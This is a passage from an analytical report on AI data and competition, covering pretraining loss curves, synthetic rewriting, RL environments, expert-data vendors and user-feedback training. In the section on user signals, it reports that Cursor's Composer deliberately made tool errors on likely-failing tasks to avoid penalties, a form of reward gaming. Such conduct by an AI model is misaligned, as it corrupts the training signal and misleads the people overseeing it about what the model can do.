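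At 10^19 operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding one effect for the recipe and another for the collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer with an old recipe could therefore get most of the benefit of a new collection. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 developer needed about 1/44 as much computing power as a 2019 developer.

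The gain from data probably comes more from its quality than its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 operations uses only about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 collection was large enough.

The collections were also public, so nobody had to own scarce data to get this 12-fold gain. It came from scraping more widely, extracting text more cleanly and filtering better, and any developer could download the result. This is good evidence that followers can catch up. But the experiment didn't include the leading developers' private collections, which may be better. Even open releases rarely come with their data recipes, so developers may well keep their best filtering methods secret.

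Patel and Han give several reasons why the result might not hold for large models:

- **Model research had another purpose.** Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and saving memory. A test that holds the computing budget at a low level misses most of this benefit.
- **Large models need less careful selection.** They have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text, as Mohri and colleagues found.
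- **Strict filtering leaves too little text.** Developers train some frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla proportions recommend, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With a strictly filtered collection, they would have to repeat the text dozens of times.

Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han's largest budget was one ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, so the factor of 3.7 may greatly understate what better models contribute at the frontier.

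Future gains from data are also uncertain, because there is a limit to how much better filtering can improve a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which could extend the stock. They mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could speed up data work by automatically testing many versions of a dataset. That would favour developers with the best models and the most computing power for experiments, even if all developers started with the same public text.

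### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

Until recently, outsiders had little direct evidence about pretraining at the frontier. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. Pachocki wants developers to agree on safety limits based partly on this measure.

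Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated. For each token in the test text, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, then averages the results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model has reached 0.732. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, GPT-6.2 Astra 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

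Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, from the earlier period, was only slightly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

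A developer that only added more text of the same kind should see its progress slow, so the acceleration needs another explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued and its stock of chips grew. Once it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of improvements at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together.

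If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying trend than either line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the earlier rate but about a quarter of the recent one.

Anthropic's curve supports this explanation in part. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and is 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Three unreleased models reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, and form the steepest part of the curve.

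The two companies use different test texts and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference could be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Catching up therefore probably explains much of OpenAI's acceleration, but Anthropic's curve suggests there was some real acceleration too.

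### What the curves say about data

These curves are strong evidence that pretraining is still improving, but weak evidence about returns to data, because OpenAI and Anthropic plotted their losses against time rather than the amount of data. Over that time, they may have changed the amount and mix of text, model size, training methods and computing power. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against computing power. A plot against the number of unique tokens would be even more useful for the question of concentration.

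Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. Staying there would still be expensive, because developers also need a lot of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His statement suggests that Anthropic lowered its loss by learning more efficiently from the data it had. But "algorithms" may include better selection of data, so the statement doesn't settle how much Patel and Han's result applies to large models.

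The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI has changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, since GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The sample of test code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from the way OpenAI measured it, and that newer models may do better on code simply because they trained on more of it. If OpenAI also trains on other parts of its own codebase, its models could score better on the test because of private data that no rival has, without getting any better at predicting other text.

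No one knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test either. If it were 0.70, the unreleased model would have almost nothing left to learn from that kind of text, but if it were 0.40, most of the possible improvement would remain.

### How much a lower loss is worth

Loss is an average over all tokens, so the same improvement can matter a lot or very little, depending on how it is spread among them. Suppose a model's loss falls by 0.02. If the improvement is spread evenly, each correct token becomes about 2% more likely, and users are unlikely to notice. But if the whole improvement is on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens falls by 2. The correct token then becomes about seven times as likely, for example rising from 10% to 74%. If those tokens are the difficult steps in a program, the model may now complete tasks that it used to fail.

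The table compares the losses of five OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. The index measures finished models, after reinforcement learning and other training.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

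GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest comparison, because OpenAI trained neither of them to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of this type improved by about 6 points a year, so 10 points is more than a year and a half of progress. But GPT-4.5 was newer, and better training after pretraining may explain some of the difference.

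Reinforcement learning raised scores even more, with almost no change in loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. Scores for Anthropic's three Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140.5, although all three had a loss of 0.279. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

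Progress in capability and in loss also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. When the loss fell quickly in 2026, capability indices showed no matching change. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens to work through a problem, so scores can rise without much change in the loss, and vice versa.

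In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov separated progress due to lower pretraining loss from other progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. About half of the frontier's progress (margin of error 35% to 75%) therefore came without any reduction in loss. Measuring the loss on code or on web text gave similar results, which reduces the worry about OpenAI's choice of test.

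Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the best closed models. If it does, a follower whose pretraining stopped improving could still advance at about half the usual pace, provided it could get enough good tasks for reinforcement learning.

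## Whether compute and money can replace scarce human data

A developer that lacks scarce human data can try to make its own by having a model write text, letting a model practise on tasks that a computer grades, or paying experts to produce new material. The first two methods use computing power to produce data and the third uses money, so they affect competition differently.

### Model collapse

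Synthetic text first became known for a failure called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. When each new model learns from the output of the one before, the models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data, and their output narrows until it is useless.

The cause is partly sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000. If a model writes 1,000 documents with the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. The next model then can't learn it, and neither can any later model.

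Model collapse depends on discarding the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Replacing the originals with an ever larger set of synthetic stories slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it.

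A simplified version with linear regression shows why. Call the first model's error 1.

- If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, so the error after n generations is n.
- If all the data accumulates, generation n adds only 1/n². The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64.
- If the data is purely synthetic but the dataset grows each time, generation n adds 1/n. That total keeps rising, though slowly.

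Even when a model's error stops growing, it can still be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on a large accumulation of synthetic data ends up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that models can keep improving on a mix of real and synthetic data if some fresh real data keeps arriving, even when its share shrinks over time.

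These theories mostly assume that a model generates data freely and nobody selects or corrects it. Developers usually start from human documents, discard bad output and keep the originals in the training mix, so pretraining experiments that do the same are better evidence.

### Rewriting human text

The most successful method so far is rewriting, in which a developer gives a model a web page and asks it to restate the contents as, say, a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the page, and the model supplies new wording. When a model instead writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords, the facts have to come from what it learned in training.

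*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods by training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large datasets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have achieved some of the same gain.

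Rewriting is also cheap. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting models of different sizes and found little benefit beyond about 1 billion parameters. In training a 6.2-billion-parameter model, replacing a 270-million-parameter rewriter with a 1-billion-parameter one raised the average test score by 2.5 points, and going up to 12 billion added only 0.2 more. The researchers then used a small model to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens, which anyone can download. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, which would cost about $44,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

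This weakens the argument that synthetic data favours whoever has the most chips. A developer that trains a 22-billion-parameter model and uses a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter needs only about 5% more computing for each rewritten token than for each human-written one. Variety in the rewriter's output seems to matter more than its size or how well it follows instructions. One rewriter that left about a third of its maths solutions incomplete produced better training data than another that followed the format perfectly but kept opening in the same way.

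### How far a small stock can stretch

The experiments most relevant to a follower are those that limit the amount of human text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models about a tenth of the text recommended under the Chinchilla proportions. They estimated that rewriting this text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating it. At 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, the models trained on rewritten text scored slightly higher than models trained on the same number of fresh human tokens.

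They also varied the stock of human text for their smallest model, which had 400 million parameters. The scores are averages over nine tests.

| Human text available | Score with repetition | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion tokens | 43.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| 1.2 billion tokens | 47.3% | 51.8% |

Rewriting text improved the models of both a follower with 0.4 billion tokens and a leader with three times as much, but it did not close the gap between them. The leader was 3.7 points ahead when both repeated their text and 4.0 points ahead when both rewrote it. The follower slightly outscored the leader when the follower rewrote its text and the leader only repeated its own.

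Some of the improvement in such results may come from outside knowledge. Yu and Xiong's rewriter, for example, started as an existing model that had learned from far more text than the experiment allowed. A follower that uses another company's model as its rewriter is partly relying on that company's data, which makes rewriting a mild form of distillation.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely removed this doubt in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They started with 5 billion tokens of human text and trained the rewriter on those tokens, adding only 1,000 example documents rewritten by a stronger model. The rewriter was no larger than the model it was helping to train. Adding its rewrites to the human text still beat the best result from human text alone at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. A model can apparently learn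 more from a document when the same facts are presented in several forms.

The best share of rewritten text rose with the computing budget. For the largest model, it was 13% when the budget allowed three passes through the human text and 71% when it allowed 24. Producing rewritten text is cheap, but training on it takes additional computing, so a developer with more chips can make more use of rewriting. Rewriting helped less when the human text came from a better collection.

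Returns to rewriting also diminish. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with 200 million tokens of web text and rewrote each document up to 32 times. The gain levelled off at about the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much human text. Inserting model-written explanations into the original documents raised this to 1.80 times.

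These numbers are much lower than Yu and Xiong's, probably because the two teams measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text and compared rewriting with a carefully tuned version of repetition. Yu and Xiong measured test scores, and questions and answers in the training text may prepare a model for tests directly. Niklaus and colleagues similarly found that rewriting text as tables greatly improved reading-comprehension scores but lowered scores on a test of common sense. The lower estimates are probably the safer guide for a developer that wants a generally better model.

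### When original writers leave

Rewriting needs human documents to start from, and the supply of new ones may deteriorate. *Market Design for AI* predicts that original creators may leave the market. It also proves that more content from everyone else, who rely on AI in their work, can't make up for the original creators' absence. Such content is different from text that a model writes by itself.

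In the paper's model, a piece of content equals the best answer plus the creator's own error plus a bias that many creators share. Buying more content averages out the individual errors, but the shared bias remains. If S is the amount of conventional content and no original content is left, the AI's precision K satisfies

K = S / (1 + (σ² + λK) × S × β²)

Precision measures how close the AI's answers are to the best answer. β measures how strongly creators share the bias, σ² is how large the bias would be without AI, and λ is how much the bias grows as AI improves and people rely on it more. Suppose β is 1 and both σ² and λ are 0.1. Precision is then 2.3 with 10 units of content and 2.66 with 100 units, and no amount of content raises it above 2.7. If people didn't rely on AI, λ would be zero and the ceiling would be 10. With λ still at 0.1, adding 5 units of original content to an unlimited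 supply of conventional content would raise precision from 2.7 to 6.4.

Several assumptions produce this result:

- **The original creators have all gone.** They leave because the developer pays everyone the same price. The paper accepts that a developer able to recognise original work could pay more for it and keep its creators.
- **The developer is short-sighted.** It maximises immediate profit, so it doesn't pay extra now to protect its future supply.
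- **Bias grows in proportion to the AI's precision.** If people learned to correct for the AI's habits, the ceiling would be higher.
- **The AI learns only from what creators write.** It has no independent way to find out whether an answer is right.

The last assumption fails wherever somebody can test an answer. A test can show whether a program works even if every programmer is wrong about it. The ceiling may therefore not apply to mathematics and software, but it seems a more serious worry for opinion, taste and much of professional judgement.

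### Learning from graded attempts

A reinforcement-learning environment supplies such a test. Among the ready-made products in Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* catalogue are 12,000 tasks based on real faults in software projects. Training on one task of this kind could go as follows:

1. The environment gives the model a copy of the project and a report of a fault, for example that a calendar rejects 29 February.
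2. The model reads the files, edits the code and runs it until it thinks it has finished. It makes eight separate attempts from the same starting point.
3. A program runs a set of tests on each attempt. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts pass, so the average is 0.25.
4. The training program compares each score with the average. In a common method called GRPO, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. The two successes get +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58.
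5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Once people have built a task and its tests, the model can generate as many attempts as the developer will pay for, without anyone having to show it a correct solution. A small amount of human work can therefore produce a large amount of training data.

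A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. If it succeeds half the time, a group of eight attempts almost always includes both successes and failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups include both, so the model has little left to learn from the task. Returns to training on the old tasks then diminish, and the developer needs harder ones.

More computing power helps with tasks that are almost too hard for the model. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of including a success, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. A developer with more chips can therefore learn more from the same tasks. Computing power seems to matter more here than it does for rewriting text, where a small model can do most of the rewriting.

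Environments can also teach skills that carry over to new tasks. In *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game*, Toloka, which sells environments, reports training Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on business tasks that software could check. After one pass through the tasks, with 72 rounds of updates, the model's scores rose by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points on three tests that were not part of the training. The gain was largest on retail customer service, which resembled much of the training data. These are a seller's own figures, but they suggest that a follower can buy real improvement, mainly in the kinds of work the environments cover.

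### Work without an answer key

Automatic grading suits code and formal proofs best, although incomplete tests may still reward an incorrect program. For a legal strategy or a treatment plan, someone has to decide what counts as success. Experts can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and another model can use it to grade answers. The model in training then learns to produce whatever scores well, even where the rubric or the grading model is wrong.

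Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train their rewriter. When they rewarded good writing but not accuracy, its paraphrases became less faithful to the source than before training, and average similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.52 on a scale that goes up to 1. A better grader that also rewarded faithfulness solved the problem, raising the average to 0.75. But that grader could compare each paraphrase with the original document, and a lawyer choosing between two strategies has no such reference.

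The supply of tasks reflects this difficulty. Mercor's catalogue offers 22,000 tasks in its two main coding collections, but its collection of professional tasks for agents has only 530 in law and 250 in medicine. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 public benchmarks that test AI agents and still leave room for improvement. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Developers may have private tests in the missing areas, so coverage is probably higher. Still, more computing power won't help much in an occupation where nobody has worked out how to grade the answers.

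Good environments are also slow to build. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that in July Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. The cost is mostly fixed, which favours the largest developers unless a specialist builds the environment once and licenses it to everyone.

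### Who sells expert data

Mercor has the most detailed public figures of any seller. Foody, its chief executive, says its network has more than 5 million experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report on Mercor's accounts. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, over four times the figure Oderinwale and Kazlauskas gave. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

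About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from developers of general-purpose models. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the customers and notes that Mercor states its revenue gross, before it pays its experts. The experts receive about two thirds of the $614 million, leaving roughly $200 million for Mercor. Most of what developers pay therefore goes toward skilled people's time, and the price of that time is unlikely to fall as quickly as the price of computing.

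Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Handshake AI and Surge AI. Surge specialises in experts' judgements about which of several answers is best. Neither Mercor's catalogue nor the reports on its accounts give prices for individual tasks, so the cost of a given improvement in a model is hard to estimate.

The sums are still modest for the leading developers. Mercor takes in $2 billion a year from all its customers, which is about 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August. This figure understates total spending on expert work because it excludes what developers pay other suppliers and what they spend on their own experts. A new developer with a few hundred million dollars would find a similar programme much harder to afford.

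### Shared or exclusive

Any developer with enough money can buy much of this data. Mercor advertises its ready-made datasets as the ones top laboratories already use, and Toloka licenses ready-made data too. Mercor's customers also include developers of open models and large companies that adapt those models for their own use. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

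Data that every developer can buy improves all their models without giving any of them an advantage, but its cost can still reduce the number of competitors. In the earlier example, at most 12 developers could break even when each spent $1 billion a year on training. If each also has to spend $500 million on the same expert data to keep up, the maximum falls to eight.

The datasets Mercor builds for individual customers may be different, because a customer would have little reason to order one if its rivals could buy it too. Mercor's public descriptions do not specify who gets exclusive rights or for how long. In its guidance on human data, Mercor calls such data core intellectual property and says that it increasingly makes sense for AI companies to collect it in-house, partly for security. After an attack on Mercor in March, Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it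 by late July. The largest developers may therefore buy common material from suppliers and keep their most valuable tasks to themselves.

Laboratories can also hire experts to get around companies that refuse to share data. Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, reports that laboratories were paying former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms for their industry knowledge instead of signing expensive contracts for company data. This can supply what experienced people know. A former banker can explain how to value a company and write a hundred realistic exercises, but she can't reproduce ten years of a bank's loan records from memory.

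In *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI*, Mercor argues that public and synthetic data can't replicate companies' internal records. Mercor has a financial interest in this claim because it pays companies for such records and supplies them to laboratories. The argument is still plausible for facts that nobody can work out or remember, such as which borrowers defaulted, but it is weaker for routine procedures, which an expert could describe or an environment could simulate.

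### Measuring how far substitution goes

Existing experiments each test one substitute, mostly on small models. In a better experiment, researchers would choose a field with scarce records and real outcomes, such as medical diagnosis, and train copies of the same model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the records. They would make several versions of each copy, with different budgets for synthetic text, graded practice and expert-written tasks. They would test every version on later patients whose diagnoses were already known, scoring common and rare conditions separately.

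Models that help write or grade the training material must never have seen the withheld records, which would otherwise leak back in. The copies with all the records must also have the same budgets as the others, because Yu and Xiong's scores show that a substitute can help a follower a great deal and still leave it just as far behind.

The result would show whether money can replace missing records, and how much it would take. If $10 million of computing and expert work made up for losing 90% of the records, a hospital group could not charge a developer much more than that for access. If the copies with few records stopped improving at a lower level however much was spent, the owners of the records would keep their bargaining power, even with the richest developer.

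## Whether user data and model outputs give leaders a lasting lead

User data gives a leader a lasting advantage only if using a model improves it and rivals can't get the same improvement another way. Coding tools provide good evidence that use improves a model. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, which suggests that rivals can get much of the improvement without the users.

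If the data feedback loop is strong, a leader's advantage with new customers should grow over time. Suppose two companies build coding assistants from the same open-weight model, with the same methods and budget, but one has a hundred times as many users. New customers try both assistants without knowing which is which. The loop is strong if they prefer the larger company's assistant by a wider margin after a year than after three months, even though the smaller company can copy that assistant. If the margin stays constant, the larger company is ahead but its lead isn't growing. If only existing customers prefer its assistant, the cause is probably habit or the assistant's stored memory of them. Published studies test only parts of this comparison.

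### How use becomes training data

Coding assistants get unusually clear signals from their users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

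0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and making none otherwise. This is a form of reinforcement learning in which users grade the suggestions without pay.

A rejection tells the company only that a suggestion was wrong, while a correction also supplies the right answer. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, turned corrections into training examples for CodeBuddy, the Chinese company Tencent's coding assistant. Suppose a programmer is writing the tax calculation for an online shop:

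1. The assistant reads the code before and after the cursor and suggests a line that adds 20% tax.
2. The programmer changes the line to look up the rate for the customer's country, then moves to another file.
3. The system takes the code she left in that gap as the right answer to the original request.
4. Another language model trims this code to the length the assistant should have suggested, and checks it for errors and passwords.
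5. The assistant trains on the original surroundings paired with the corrected line.

Conversations are harder to learn from because a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up, so companies look for indirect signs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor tracks whether edits by Composer, its coding agent, stay in the code and whether the user's next message is a complaint.

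Training on these signals can teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first threw out attempts in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor had to notice both problems and change the rewards, so a company with more users doesn't automatically get a better model.

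### Measured gains

| Product | Users' acceptance of suggestions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBuddy, Tencent's own developers | 25.7% to 35.7% | AI-written share of code rose from 35.2% to 38.3% |
| CodeBuddy, outside users | 25.0% to 37.6% | AI-written share of code rose from 36.1% to 40.6% |
| Cursor Tab | 28% higher than before | 21% fewer suggestions |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | – | Lasting edits up 2.28%, complaints down 3.13% |

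Echo's gains are the largest, but much of the improvement may have come from processing the data better rather than having more of it. Acceptance rose among Tencent's own developers over five months, during which Dong and colleagues kept improving how they extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the examples. Their main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. A rival that knew these techniques would need only enough users to collect a similar set.

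A rival might not need many users to collect 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy had just over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day, so 50,000 examples equal less than 2% of one day's requests. If only one request in 20 produced a usable example, a rival with 100 equally active users could collect 50,000 in about five weeks.

When Dong and colleagues increased the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000, the model's output matched programmers' code more closely, with no clear levelling off. They conclude that a company can keep improving its model by collecting more data, and that wide use creates a "strategic moat". The evidence is too weak to support these conclusions, because the number of examples grew less than sevenfold, and performance can keep rising over that range even when returns diminish steeply.

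The results for outside users are more informative. Data from Tencent's developers raised acceptance among people at other organisations by over 12 percentage points, so the model had learned something general. This helps a leader win new customers, but it also suggests a rival could learn much the same from other programmers.

Cursor Tab's gain came mostly from interrupting programmers less often with suggestions they didn't want. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25. Composer's improvements are small, but they were measured in a direct test of two versions on live users.

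GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also reports higher acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages after training the assistant on data from Microsoft employees' use of it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained on data from Copilot's free and individual paid plans unless users opt out, but not on data from its business and enterprise plans. A company can therefore have many large customers without training on their work, which probably includes some of the rare, difficult cases where more data would help most.

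All these results compare a product with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show whether spending the same money on expert-written tasks would have improved the model as much.

### Why many users still help

A large user base probably helps most by speeding up experiments. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal from Composer's users as noisy and say they need large batches of data to make progress. Cursor can collect the data, retrain Composer, test it and release a new version in about five hours.

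Suppose half of an agent's edits stay in the code, and a new version raises that share to 51%. A company needs about 39,000 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test takes 11 weeks at 1,000 edits a day across both versions, and less than two hours at a million a day.

A smaller company can still detect large improvements. If the new version raised the share to 60%, about 390 edits from each version would be enough. But detecting an improvement a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many edits. As diminishing returns shrink each improvement, a large user base can therefore become more useful for testing, even though each user's data adds less to training.

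### Shared improvements, memory and switching

A better coding model helps every user, but a rival may be able to reproduce its skill. An assistant's memory of one person's projects, like a thermostat's record of one household, mainly discourages that person from leaving, because a rival can't reproduce a history it has never seen.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average. Such a version would benefit everyone at one company but few people elsewhere, so it could make a large customer less likely to leave Cursor without making Cursor much more attractive to others.

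Businesses can limit their dependence on any one model by using several. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Kong attributes a recent surge in the use of open-weight models to the high price of flagship ones. These are individual executives' accounts, but they fit the earlier finding that usage on OpenRouter has become more dispersed. The Bing experiment suggests that people who use a chatbot at home may switch less readily.

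Cursor divides its work among suppliers, but it has also built its own models, Composer 2 and 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivals OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. The company that runs a product sees which suggestions its users keep, even when another company made the underlying model, so the feedback loop from user data can strengthen a popular application instead of a frontier developer. Others can use this method too, since RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an open-source recipe for training on accepted and rejected code.

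### Robots that learn from deployment

Robots also learn from use, and a rival can't obtain a fleet's experience by querying it online. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two firms that deploy machines such as warehouse robots over two periods. Data from the first period makes the robots more productive in the second. Each firm learns only from its own fleet unless the two pool their data.

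With simple numbers, a firm's profit is

profit = K₁ + K₂ × η(N) − K₁² − (K₂ − K₁)²

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of robots the firm has in the first and second periods, in thousands. Output per robot is 1 in the first period and η(N) in the second, where N is the number of first-period robots whose data the firm can use. The squared terms are the cost of buying robots. We assume that data can at most double output per robot. The table compares a curve that flattens early, η = 2 − e^(−2N), with one that rises for longer, η = 2 − e^(−N/4).

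| | Learning ends early | Learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Second-period output per robot, separate data | 1.96 | 1.28 |
| Second-period output per robot, pooled data | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Effect of pooling on first-period robots | 5% fewer | 5% more |

Pooling data gives a firm less reason to deploy robots just to collect data when learning ends early, because the other firm's data is enough to train its robots almost fully. When learning continues, pooling makes robots so much more productive that both firms buy more of them from the start.

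A head start also lasts longer when learning continues for longer. Suppose a leader has 1,600 robots, a follower has 800, and they keep their data separate. The leader's advantage in output per robot is 0.16 on the curve that flattens early and 0.15 on the curve that flattens later. If both fleets double, the advantage falls to 0.04 on the first curve but grows to 0.22 on the second. It would eventually shrink on the second curve too, but only with much larger fleets.

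Tong and Manea prove that pooling data raises the firms' combined profit if the price of their output is fixed. Both firms still deploy too few robots at first, because neither counts how its data benefits the other. If they compete for the same customers, pooling makes both produce more, which lowers the price. Each can then earn less than if it had kept its data to itself. The loss from sharing is largest where learning continues, which is also where a follower most needs the leader's data.

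The two firms in the model are identical, but a leader with a larger fleet would have even less reason to share. The model also leaves out simulation, which might give a follower some of the experience it lacks.

Tong and Manea note that China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and had over two million in operation by 2024. These robots could become an important source of data, but many repeat fixed movements, so they probably generate less useful experience than their number suggests.

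### How far open-weight models trail

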